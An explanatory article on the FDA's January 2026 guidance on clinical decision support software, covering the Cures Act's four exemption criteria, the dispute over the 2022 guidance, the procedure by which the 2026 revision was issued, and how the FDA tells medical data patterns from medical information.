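# The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software

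## When decision support software counts as a medical device

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. US law treats some of it as a medical device and some as ordinary software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency distinguishes the two. The FDA issued the current revision on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction.

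Three everyday tools show the range of decision support software. A doctor who prescribes a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, to a patient with asthma may see a warning, because such drugs can narrow the airways. A risk calculator uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test result to estimate the risk of a heart attack or similar event. Another program finds a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in the patient's record and lists possible treatments in order of priority.

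The drug warning and the treatment list resemble examples in the guidance and fall outside the device rules, provided the clinician can check the reasoning behind them. The risk calculator resembles the guidance's examples of tools that give a single recommendation. The FDA still considers these tools devices but does not intend to enforce the device rules against them.

### The device definition

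Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (the Act) defines "device". The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, lists physical things, such as an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance or implant, and any "similar or related article". An article on that list is a device if an official drug compendium recognizes it, or if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease or to affect the structure or a function of the body. Products that achieve their main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolized are not devices, and most of them are drugs.

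The list doesn't mention software, but the FDA has long regulated programs that fit the definition. Decision support software can fit it because the definition covers products intended for diagnosis or treatment, so whether a program counts as a device depends largely on what it is for.

The eCFR regulation *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. Evidence of that intent can come from what they say about the product, its design, or how they distribute it. A disclaimer is therefore weak evidence if the product's design and marketing indicate a different use.

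In its training slides, the FDA uses two diapers to show how a product's intended purpose can make it a medical device. Both keep clothes dry, but the adult diaper has a medical purpose because it is for incontinent patients, while the infant diaper has none. The same distinction applies to software. The FDA notes in the guidance that a program that analyzes images of the retina to let staff into a secure building is not a device. A program that examined similar images for signs of eye disease would be one.

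### What device status requires

The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* lists the duties of a device maker. The maker must register its establishment with the agency, confirm the details every year and list the devices it makes. It must run a quality management system that covers design, manufacture, labeling and servicing. The current version of the rule for these systems took effect on February 2, 2026, and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. The maker must also follow the FDA's labeling rules and get approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board before starting a clinical study of a significant-risk device.

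How the FDA reviews a device before sale depends on the device's risk. The agency sorts devices into classes I, II and III, with stricter controls for each higher class. Most class I devices are exempt from this premarket review. Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* describes a separate route, De Novo classification, for novel devices of low to moderate risk. Most class III devices, which are high-risk, need premarket approval, and the application must include clinical data.

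Some devices are sold without prior review, but other duties still apply, including the duty to report harm. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of receiving information, from any source, reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days when the problem calls for urgent action to protect the public, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They need not report malfunctions that have hurt nobody,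 and these requirements do not apply to doctors' offices.

The FDA's requirements for devices don't apply to software that is not a device. Suppose an interaction checker misses an allergy because of a programming error. The maker has to tell the FDA if the checker is a device and the error could seriously hurt someone. If the checker isn't a device, the maker can fix the error without telling the agency.

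### The exclusion of 2016

Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains that section 3060(a) added section 520(o) to that act, which lists the excluded functions, and section 3060(d) changed the device definition to match.

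The list, now in the U.S. Code, has five entries. Four cover administrative software such as billing and scheduling, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and software that stores, transfers or displays laboratory and device data. The entries for records and laboratory data do not cover software that interprets or analyzes that information. Decision support often has to analyze data to be useful, and Congress gave it a separate entry, section 520(o)(1)(E), with more conditions.

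That entry is one long sentence, which the FDA divides into four criteria:

1. The function is not "intended to acquire, process, or analyze a medical image", a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on blood, tissue or another sample), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system (equipment that takes measurements from the body, such as the leads of an electrocardiogram, or ECG).
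2. Its purpose is displaying, analyzing or printing medical information, whether about a patient or of a general kind, such as peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is also to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, and these recommendations concern the prevention, diagnosis or treatment of a disease or condition.
4. It enables that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

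A function must meet all four criteria to be excluded from the device definition. A program that analyzes X-rays fails Criterion 1 and remains a device, even if it fully explains its reasoning. A program that uses only guidelines and typed notes is still a device if it doesn't show how it reached its advice, because it fails Criterion 4. The FDA calls the functions that pass "Non-Device CDS". It defines a health care professional (HCP) as anyone a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to give health care. This includes nurses, pharmacists and psychologists as well as doctors, but not patients or family caregivers.

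Criterion 4 concerns what the software's maker intends and equips clinicians to do. Going by the wording alone, a tool does not become a device just because some busy doctors accept its advice without looking at the reasons.

Section 3060(b) requires a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. The fourth, the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), drew on published studies, expert interviews, adverse event reports and public comments, and found more benefits than risks to patient safety. This is mildly reassuring, but makers of excluded software don't have to report harm under the device rules, so having few reports of harm is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for devices.

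### When the exclusion does not hold

The four criteria do not directly test how badly a patient could be hurt, so they apply equally to a tool that recommends allergy pills and one that recommends chemotherapy. Two exceptions later in section 520(o) take severity into account.

Section 520(o)(3) lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, bring software back under regulation after finding that use of a software function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the reasons, the evidence and a proposed order. The public then has at least 30 calendar days to comment before the Secretary issues a final order or withdraws the proposal. *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes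 this as a process to "claw back" software into the device definition. The process can apply to decision support, patient record software and software that stores or displays device data, but not to administrative or lifestyle software.

In making the finding the Secretary must consider four things:

- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the function did not perform as intended
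- how far the function is meant to support a clinician's own judgment
- whether the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the information or recommendation
- who will use the function, and in what setting

Criteria 3 and 4 already cover two of these. The likelihood and severity of harm is new, so a tool could meet every criterion and still be regulated because its mistakes would be too dangerous.

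The other exception is for software that meets the legal test for class III, the class that normally needs premarket approval. Section 520(o)(4) preserves the FDA's authority to regulate such software as a device, and the text does not require the notice and comment procedure for this exception. The same paragraph preserves the agency's authority over software used in making and transfusing blood and blood components, and its discretion not to enforce the rules against a device.

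### Functions, products and the weight of guidance

Section 520(o) refers to software functions. A function is one distinct purpose of a product, and a product can have many. So in *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for software makers, the FDA tells them to list their product's functions and go through the questions separately for each. A function's status does not depend on whether it runs on a phone or on a hospital server.

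A software product can contain both device and non-device functions. A cardiology package, for example, might analyze ECG waveforms to detect atrial fibrillation and also list treatments for patients whose records already show that diagnosis. In the FDA's examples, this kind of waveform analysis is a device function, while the treatment list can be Non-Device CDS. Section 520(o)(2) forbids the FDA to regulate the list as a device merely because it comes in the same package. But when the FDA assesses the waveform function, it may consider how the list affects that function's safety and effectiveness.

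The criteria are law, but the FDA's explanations of them are not legally binding. The FDA states that guidance documents generally "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities" and that the word "should" in them marks a recommendation. It wrote in its 2019 guidance that a maker may take a different approach if that approach satisfies the statute and regulations. For Criterion 4, the 2026 guidance lists many items to include in the software or its labeling, but the agency accepts other methods that let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation. A maker who departs from the guidance does not break the law by doing so, but it takes on the job of showing the FDA, which has already published a different reading, that its own reading fits the Act.

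### Exempt, or a device left alone

Software makers can avoid the FDA's device requirements in two ways that look similar to outsiders. If a function meets the four criteria and no exception applies, it is not a device, so the requirements do not apply. Under enforcement discretion, the product is still a device and the requirements do apply, but the FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce them.

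In both cases the maker can sell the software without asking the FDA first. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy*, a note for innovators from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, warns that under enforcement discretion the FDA can still enforce the rules later if unexpected risks emerge. It advises companies to write down why they believe the policy covers their product, in case a regulator asks. By contrast, to take away an exemption on grounds of serious harm, the government would have to publish its finding and evidence and allow time for comments, under section 520(o)(3).

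That makes an exemption the safer position, though perhaps by less than it seems. The FDA can also change how it interprets the four criteria by issuing new guidance, as it did in January 2026, and may then judge a borderline function differently without issuing an order.

### One tool, four criteria

One of the FDA's examples is a program for patients with end-stage renal disease, the final stage of kidney failure. It compares the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record with practice guidelines, then gives the clinician a list of treatment options.

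The program meets Criterion 1 because it uses no images, signals or patterns. A potassium level in a medical record is a finished result, even though it comes from an in vitro diagnostic device. The signal is the electrical or optical response inside the laboratory instrument, which the program does not use. The program meets Criterion 2 because the diagnosis, results and demographics are medical information about a patient, and the guidelines are general medical information. It meets Criterion 3 because its output goes to a clinician and is a list of options to choose from.

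Criterion 4 takes more work to meet. In the FDA's example, the labeling and the program together state the intended use, the intended clinician and the patient population. The decision is not urgent, so the clinician has time to read. The program identifies the data it needs and the guidelines it applies, and a plain-language description explains how its developers built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the program shows how details in the record match the guidelines' conditions for a treatment and flags any expected information that is missing. A kidney specialist who disagrees with the list can find the source of the disagreement.

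Small changes could make the program a medical device. If it also analyzed an ultrasound scan of the kidneys, it would fail Criterion 1. A version for patients to use at home would fail Criterion 3, and a version that did not disclose its guidelines would fail Criterion 4. If the program named one treatment instead of several, the FDA would regard the output as a specific directive, which also fails Criterion 3. However, if that treatment were the only clinically appropriate one and the program otherwise met the criteria, the FDA says it would not enforce the device requirements.

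## How the January 2026 guidance came about

The FDA had issued guidance on the decision support exemption three times before January 2026. *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists a draft in 2017, a revised draft in 2019 and a final version in 2022, and describes each as a substantial overhaul. The 2026 revision changed less, but it changed the parts that software companies had opposed most strongly.

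### Two drafts and a stricter final text

The 2017 draft came a year after Congress created the exemption. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, soon objected to it. The coalition's general counsel is Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green. According to an article excerpted in the firm's *Bradley Merrill Thompson and CDS Coalition Discuss the FDA's Draft Guidance*, the coalition complained about an early draft, apparently this one, saying that the FDA had ignored risk and would end up regulating many low-risk programs already on the market.

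The four criteria leave out risk, but in its 2019 draft the agency proposed to account for it through enforcement discretion for some lower-risk tools. The drafts would also have covered some consumer software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's summary.

The final guidance of September 28, 2022 dropped the proposal. An app that helps people choose a hay fever remedy, for example, can't qualify for the exemption because its users aren't clinicians. Under the drafts, its maker could hope that the FDA would choose not to regulate it. After 2022, the maker had to look for another FDA policy that covered the app.

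The 2022 guidance also narrowed the exemption for clinicians' tools. The FDA now held that software failed Criterion 3 if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it was meant for urgent decisions. A risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific answer. The agency's main worry was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It thought clinicians were more likely to do this when software gave them a single answer.

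These changes affected common hospital software. MedTech Dive reported at the time that the FDA would regulate programs as devices if they search patient records for signs of stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alert a clinician.

### The campaign against the 2022 guidance

The trade reporter McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". Thompson was among the first to object, telling BioWorld that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute, including the one about time-critical decisions.

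On February 6, 2023, the coalition filed a citizen petition, a formal request for an agency to take or reverse an action. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) recounts the history behind it. The coalition formed in 2012, after an FDA workshop on the subject, and proposed that software should be exempt from device regulation if it was "suitably transparent". The reasoning was that a doctor who can see how a program reached its advice can reach an independent conclusion, so any mistake is a matter for the state boards that oversee medical practice. After the FDA declined the proposal, the coalition took it to Congress, where its efforts helped produce the exemption in the Cures Act.

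The petitioners had lobbied for the law they accused the FDA of misreading. This gives them some insight into its purpose, but they also had a commercial stake in a broad reading, and courts interpret the words Congress passed rather than what lobbyists hoped for.

In its petition, the coalition asked the FDA to rescind and amend the guidance. It wanted the agency to accept that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency doesn't automatically make software a device. Medtech Insight's *Petition Argues FDA's CDS Software Guidance Violates The Law* reported that the coalition also objected to the procedure. Thompson said the petition would also help companies that chose to follow their own reading of the Act instead of the guidance show that they were acting in good faith.

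The FDA had six months to respond. The coalition wrote again on June 8, 2023, this time to the commissioner, Robert Califf (McCarty, 2023, *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance*). In July, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition to withdraw the guidance (McCarty, 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). The FDA responded to the petitions in 2025, according to Ropes & Gray. The 2022 guidance stayed in place until January 2026.

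In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician, told FDA Commissioner Robert Califf that the agency had ignored Congress and had shown no specific safety problem that would justify more oversight. He also pointed out that many small medical practices had built their own tools and could now be regulated as device makers. Cassidy was then the senior minority member of the committee, which handles health legislation, and had become its chairman by January 2026.

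Cassidy asked the FDA eight questions and requested answers by May 1, 2024. He wanted to know what the FDA had learned between the 2019 draft and the 2022 guidance that justified the change, and how many decision support tools it had classed as devices before then. He asked what evidence it had reviewed on automation bias, including any reports of harm to patients. He also asked whether developers would have to pay the fees that device companies pay, and why the FDA had made the change through guidance instead of a formal rule with public comment.

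Cassidy faulted the FDA for not showing that the tools were "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", which is the test for bringing exempt software back under regulation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the FDA's position was that the tools had never met the four criteria for exemption. If so, it didn't need to make that finding. The question about automation bias is harder to answer, because the agency had based much of its stricter reading on that bias.

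Lawyers who advise software companies had more practical complaints. Covington noted that developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even when only one option made medical sense. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) recalled that the 2022 disclosure requirements had seemed "virtually impossible to meet". They were unsure how a company could explain its software well enough for a clinician to check it without giving away trade secrets.

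The 2022 guidance had fewer defenders than critics. MedTech Dive named two organizations that welcomed its clarity, Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in ECG data. The Mayo Clinic's support is little evidence that it agreed with the disputed parts, because software that analyzes ECG signals fails Criterion 1 under the statute itself. Bayesian Health's support is better evidence, because the FDA had just said it would regulate sepsis alerts. But a company that already plans to go through FDA review has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same.

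### The announcement of January 6, 2026

Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the new guidance on January 6, 2026, in a video on X and in a talk at the Consumer Electronics Show, a technology trade fair. He said its purpose was to "cut unnecessary regulation" and "promote innovation", and that the FDA had to "adapt with the times". He later spoke of regulation moving "at Silicon Valley speed".

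Makary mainly criticized the 2022 guidance for pushing developers to "build dumber software". Under that guidance, a program that identified the one suitable drug for a patient was a device, but it could be exempt if it listed that drug among several others, so developers had a reason to make their programs less decisive. Makary predicted that removing this incentive would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, though public reports of the speech give no basis for the figure.

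Makary also said the agency should be "less paternalistic" and trust clinicians, and he seemed to reject the idea that it should protect them from relying too much on a computer. The guidance is more cautious than the speech. It still describes automation bias as a source of medical errors and still treats urgent decisions as a reason to regulate. In the same speech, Makary described an AI tool that helps doctors with colonoscopy images and said the FDA would not stop a doctor from using it. Ropes & Gray found this hard to reconcile with the guidance, because software that analyzes medical images fails Criterion 1.

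Makary presented the revision as good for artificial intelligence, but the document contains very little about it. The FDA mentions "AI/ML techniques" only as one example of a method that a developer might describe to clinicians.

On the same day, the FDA also revised its general wellness guidance, which covers low-risk products for things like fitness and sleep that companies can sell without FDA oversight. The new version extends the policy to wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin, if the maker offers them only for wellness and meets several other conditions. For example, the maker must have validated any displayed values that resemble clinical ones.

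The FDA had taken a stricter position in July 2025, when it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says the feature is for. Less than six months later, it included a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure among its examples of general wellness products.

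On January 7 the FDA withdrew a third document, a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software that is itself a medical device. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) treats the withdrawal as part of the same deregulatory push. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* explains that the document had adopted principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. In the decision support guidance reissued on January 29, the FDA still lists the withdrawn document among its "existing policies" and links to the forum's copy.

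Makary promised further changes, including a new framework for regulating AI and about half as many digital health guidances, but he resigned on May 12, 2026, before finishing the work. Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner but withdrew the nomination in November, as support among Senate Republicans seemed to waver. On November 30 the administration named Sara Brenner, formerly the agency's second-in-command, as the next temporary head, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote that Brenner "will soon take over".

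### Was it a minor change?

The FDA published the January 6 text as a final guidance without first releasing a draft or asking for comments. Whether it was allowed to do this depends on how big the change was.

The FDA's rules (21 CFR 10.115) divide guidance documents into two levels. Level 1 includes documents that change an interpretation or policy in more than a minor way, and documents on highly controversial issues. The FDA normally has to publish a draft of these and consider comments before they take effect. It can skip that step if it decides that prior comment is "not feasible or appropriate". Level 2 documents, which cover existing practices and minor changes, can take effect as soon as the FDA posts them.

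A history note on the last page of the current guidance describes the January 2026 revisions as "issued under Level 2 guidance procedures". The FDA took no comments before issuing either the January 6 text or the small correction of January 29, which fits Level 2 procedures for both. The label could also be read as applying only to the correction, because the same entry describes it.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) questions that choice. The law firm argues that the size of the changes and Makary's statements point to Level 1, and it saw no sign that the FDA had found prior comment unfeasible or inappropriate. It suggests that opponents might be able to challenge the guidance under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that break required procedures. Gonzalez and Newberger also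 thought it unusual for the FDA to skip public comment on changes that were "more than minor".

The FDA's best reply is that the guidance changed little. Covington saw no "fundamental deregulatory shift" in the new text, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific answer fails Criterion 3 and that tools for urgent decisions are devices. Much of the rest restates the 2022 positions in friendlier words. Arnold & Porter themselves acknowledge that the choice of procedure may mean FDA policy has not changed much, "despite the fanfare".

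That reply is more convincing about the FDA's interpretation of the law than about its policy. The maker of a cardiovascular risk calculator had to expect device regulation under the 2022 guidance, but under the 2026 guidance it can sell a calculator like the one in the FDA's example without review. That is a large change for the company, and a policy change that is more than minor belongs in Level 1 even if the agency reads the statute as it did before. The subject was also plainly controversial, having drawn two petitions and a senator's letter. The Level 1 argument seems stronger, though no court has ruled on it.

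Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's commentary, observes that the new guidance has not provoked the kind of backlash the 2022 version did. Even a good argument against the guidance needs someone willing to bring it, and the people who fought the 2022 version mostly got something they wanted. Cassidy had complained that the FDA made its 2022 changes without formal rulemaking, but those changes at least followed two drafts. The 2026 changes, which gave the industry much of what it had asked for, involved even less public input.

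Nobody appears to have sued over the decision support guidance by early December 2026. Anyone can still send comments to the FDA's docket, FDA-2017-D-6569, but the agency warns that it may not act on them until it next revises the document.

A lawsuit over a different guidance could test similar arguments. On July 14, 2026, anti-tobacco groups, a pediatrician and a parent sued the FDA in federal court in Maryland, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Advocacy Groups Sue FDA Over May 2026 Enforcement Guidance* (2026). They are challenging a May guidance that lets some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches stay on the market while the FDA reviews them. They argue, among other things, that the agency made more than a minor change on a highly controversial issue and should have followed Level 1 procedures. The same court struck down an earlier FDA guidance that gave such products more time to comply.

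The tobacco case is only a partial match. Its plaintiffs also rely on a tobacco law that requires FDA authorization before sale, and the FDA gave a reason for skipping prior comment, though the plaintiffs call that reason legally insufficient. For decision support software, the agency has offered only the Level 2 label. That label will be harder to defend if the Maryland court takes a strict view of what counts as minor. If the court takes a loose view, a future commissioner could withdraw the new leniency as quickly as Makary introduced it.

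### The 2022 and 2026 texts compared

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Two drafts came first | No draft or prior comment |
| Patterns (Criterion 1) | Recognizes a continuum between single and continuous samples | Adds that occasional readings, such as routine vital signs, are generally not a pattern |
| Medical information (Criterion 2) | Information normally shared in a clinical conversation | Other information can qualify if accepted sources support its relevance |
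| Single recommendation (Criterion 3) | Device | Still a device, but no enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Risk scores (Criterion 3) | Device | Blanket statement deleted; enforcement discretion for some scores |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail Criterion 3 | Fail Criterion 4; some examples still cite both |
| Automation bias | Discussed under Criterion 3 | Moved to Criterion 4 |
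| Explaining the software (Criterion 4) | Detailed account of inputs and logic | Summary suited to the user, avoiding information overload |

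## Which data an exempt tool may use

An exempt program must not use medical images, signals or patterns (Criterion 1) and must use medical information (Criterion 2). The FDA reads the two criteria as a pair, with Criterion 1 describing the inputs of devices and Criterion 2 the inputs of exempt software.

The FDA's examples closely link the two data criteria. The agency describes 32 software functions that are devices and tells readers to assume that a function meets any criterion the example doesn't mention. On that basis, 23 of the functions fail both criteria and the other nine meet both. So a developer mostly has to decide whether each input is a signal or information.

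Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) note in a set of FDA slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, that commenters on the 2019 draft had asked the agency to explain the difference.

A tool that uses an excluded type of data isn't exempt, even if its output would be allowed. In one of the FDA's examples, a program examines the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image and gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Criterion 3 allows ranked lists, but the program is still a device because it analyzes an image.

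### Images, signals and patterns

Medical images include anything that an X-ray, CT, ultrasound or MRI machine produces to view part of the body. They also include pictures taken for a medical purpose, such as photographs of skin or digital slides of tissue. A picture from any other source becomes a medical image when software analyzes it for a medical purpose. In an October 2022 webinar, FDA staff gave the example of a program that looks at a smartphone photo of a mole to decide whether the mole is malignant.

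A signal is, roughly, a raw measurement, such as the response inside a laboratory instrument before software turns it into a test result. A signal can also come from a signal acquisition system, which takes measurements from within, attached to or outside the body for a medical purpose. In 2026 the FDA added that such a system may use "continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement".

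A pattern consists of "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements", either of a signal or from a signal acquisition system. The FDA's examples are:

- an ECG waveform, which a machine creates from the heart's electrical signals
- a genetic sequence, or a file listing only the places where a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence
- the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that measures glucose repeatedly over time

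The Act covers software meant to "acquire, process, or analyze" these kinds of data, and the FDA reads those verbs broadly. Software that sharpens a scan or measures a lump in it fails Criterion 1. So does software that takes a finished ECG waveform from another company's device and interprets what it means for the patient.

### Why the report is allowed and the scan is not

A program can receive the same medical fact as raw data or as a finding that someone has already written down. The FDA accepts the written finding as medical information. Its examples include a radiologist's report of a "BIRADS category 4 lesion", which means a suspicious area in the breast, and an ECG report on which a clinician has noted signs of atrial fibrillation.

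One exempt program uses a patient's age and sex and a radiologist's report of low bone density and tiny fractures. It lists follow-up options, such as regular bone scans, weight-bearing exercise or a visit to a specialist. If the program analyzed the scan itself to find the fractures, it would be a device.

The FDA's stated reason is mostly that it has long regulated software that analyzes images and signals. There is also a practical reason. A family doctor can read a radiologist's report and see what information the program was given. To check a program that analyzes the scan itself, the doctor would have to interpret the scan too, and many doctors aren't trained to do that.

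The FDA lets an exempt tool use findings from software as well as from people. The tool may take in a summary of what legally marketed computer-aided detection software found, such as the number of places it marked on an image. A company can therefore analyze the image in a device function and pass the results to an exempt one.

The FDA treats genetic data in much the same way. In one example, a program can be exempt if it identifies approved treatments that match a test result typed in by a clinician. The test is FDA-authorized and looks for mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects which drugs work against some lung cancers. In another example, the FDA considers a program a device if it takes a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved treatments based on them.

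Both programs recommend drugs to a clinician. FDA staff said in 2022 that the program using the variant file met Criterion 3, so its output was not the problem. The relevant difference is likely that the authorized test has already identified which mutations matter for the first program, while the second has to pick the important variants out of the file.

In the EGFR example, the patient must also have the type of lung cancer for which the test was validated. This follows from a general rule that a device's results count as medical information when people use them in line with the device's FDA-required labeling. A program that applied the same result to a different cancer could not rely on that rule.

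Exempt programs can use some genetic information. One reads a patient's family history, past mammogram results and BRCA1 status (whether the patient has a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer), and may then recommend that the clinician consider more frequent screening.

### How many readings make a pattern

Numbers that would each count as medical information on their own can become a pattern when a program uses a series of them. In 2022 the FDA called sampling frequency "an important consideration" in distinguishing medical information from a pattern. *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, described this as a new concept.

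The FDA removed the sentence about sampling frequency from the 2026 text. It now explains instead that "discrete, episodic, or intermittent point-in-time" measurements, such as routine vital signs from separate visits, generally don't make a pattern by themselves.

The edits to Criterion 1 changed less than they seem to. The FDA still describes a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and it still gives sampling frequency as the reason two of its examples fail the criterion. Every example that failed in 2022 still fails. At a town hall for industry on March 11, FDA staff said the edits "do not fundamentally change our understanding" of the criterion (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger also saw "more a clarification than a real change".

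The FDA has not said where on the continuum a series of readings becomes a pattern. A participant in the 2022 webinar asked exactly that, pointing out how varied the examples were. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, replied that there was no single cutoff because diseases and situations differ. The examples at least give developers something to compare their own tools with:

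| Input | How often | FDA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals between heartbeats | Five in a row | Pattern |
| Continuous glucose monitor readings | Every 30 minutes | Pattern |
| Blood oxygen and heart rate | Hourly | Pattern |
| Troponin blood tests | Repeatedly over 24 hours | Pattern |
| Heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, for example from a wearable | Daily | Not faulted as a pattern |
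| Basic metabolic panel | Daily | Medical information |
| Steps walked | Daily average | Medical information |
| Laboratory glucose test | Single result | Medical information |

In these examples, readings count as a pattern if they come several times a day, but not if they come once a day or less often. The FDA has not adopted this as a rule, but it fits the examples better than the written definition does. Taken literally, "repeated measurements" would include a blood test that a hospital does every morning.

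The heartbeat intervals come from a Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder. Five of them usually span only a few seconds, and they are already in the patient's medical record as numbers, but the FDA still treats them as a pattern. A program that uses them to diagnose atrial fibrillation fails Criterion 1, and so does one that only flags a possible irregularity and suggests more tests. A program that uses the hourly oxygen and heart rate readings also fails, even though those readings can come from the record too, so storing a pattern in the record doesn't turn it into medical information.

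A metabolic panel is a routine set of blood tests that measures levels such as sodium and potassium, as well as kidney function. An exempt program interprets a hospital patient's daily results and recommends several intravenous fluids that might keep the patient hydrated. It may also suggest further tests.

The step count is closer to the limit of what an exempt tool may use. The program suggests follow-up options for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing difficult, based on their average daily step count. A step counter takes measurements all day, and the program shows how the patient's averages change over time. It also warns the clinician about missing days and large differences between days.

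The FDA nevertheless counts the program as exempt, probably in part because the daily average reduces a stream of movement data to one number that a doctor can easily understand. Another reason may be that many activity monitors are not medical devices, since their makers don't sell them for a medical purpose.

None of the examples covers vital signs that a nurse takes every four or six hours. These are intermittent, so the new sentence in the 2026 guidance seems to support treating them as medical information. But they are repeated measurements within a single hospital stay, and the FDA's example of an acceptable series involves separate visits. A developer can email the agency's digital health staff or file a 513(g) request to find out how the FDA would classify a product.

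### Troponin tests and wearable readings

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. In one of the FDA's examples, a program analyzes a series of troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack. The FDA says this program analyzes a pattern and fails Criterion 1.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. Each troponin result is a finished laboratory value, like the potassium level the FDA lists as medical information. Hospitals usually repeat the test hours apart, so the measurements are discrete and intermittent.

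The example also fits poorly with O'Leary's rule of thumb from the FDA webinar, which was to ask whether clinicians might normally exchange the information in a hallway conversation. It would be normal to mention that a patient's blood pressure is increasing, but less normal to go through hundreds of readings. Doctors could easily discuss a handful of troponin results in a hallway.

The Act's wording is another difficulty. It refers to "a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device" and "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". A troponin test is an in vitro diagnostic test, and "pattern" appears only in the second phrase. The FDA could reply that its description of signal acquisition systems includes collecting blood samples, but that seems unconvincing for a routine laboratory test. A company contesting the example would probably start with this wording.

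The best defense of the FDA's position is that the program depends on how troponin rises and falls. The shape of that curve, like the shape of an ECG waveform, contains information that no single result does. But the same argument would apply to other programs that rely on changes over time, including one that the FDA treats differently.

That program helps clinicians manage heart failure. It uses information such as daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, or other output from a wearable, to predict whether a patient will need to go to the hospital. The FDA considers it a device because of its specific output and the urgency of the decision, but doesn't say it fails Criterion 1 or 2. FDA staff said in the 2022 webinar that the program met both.

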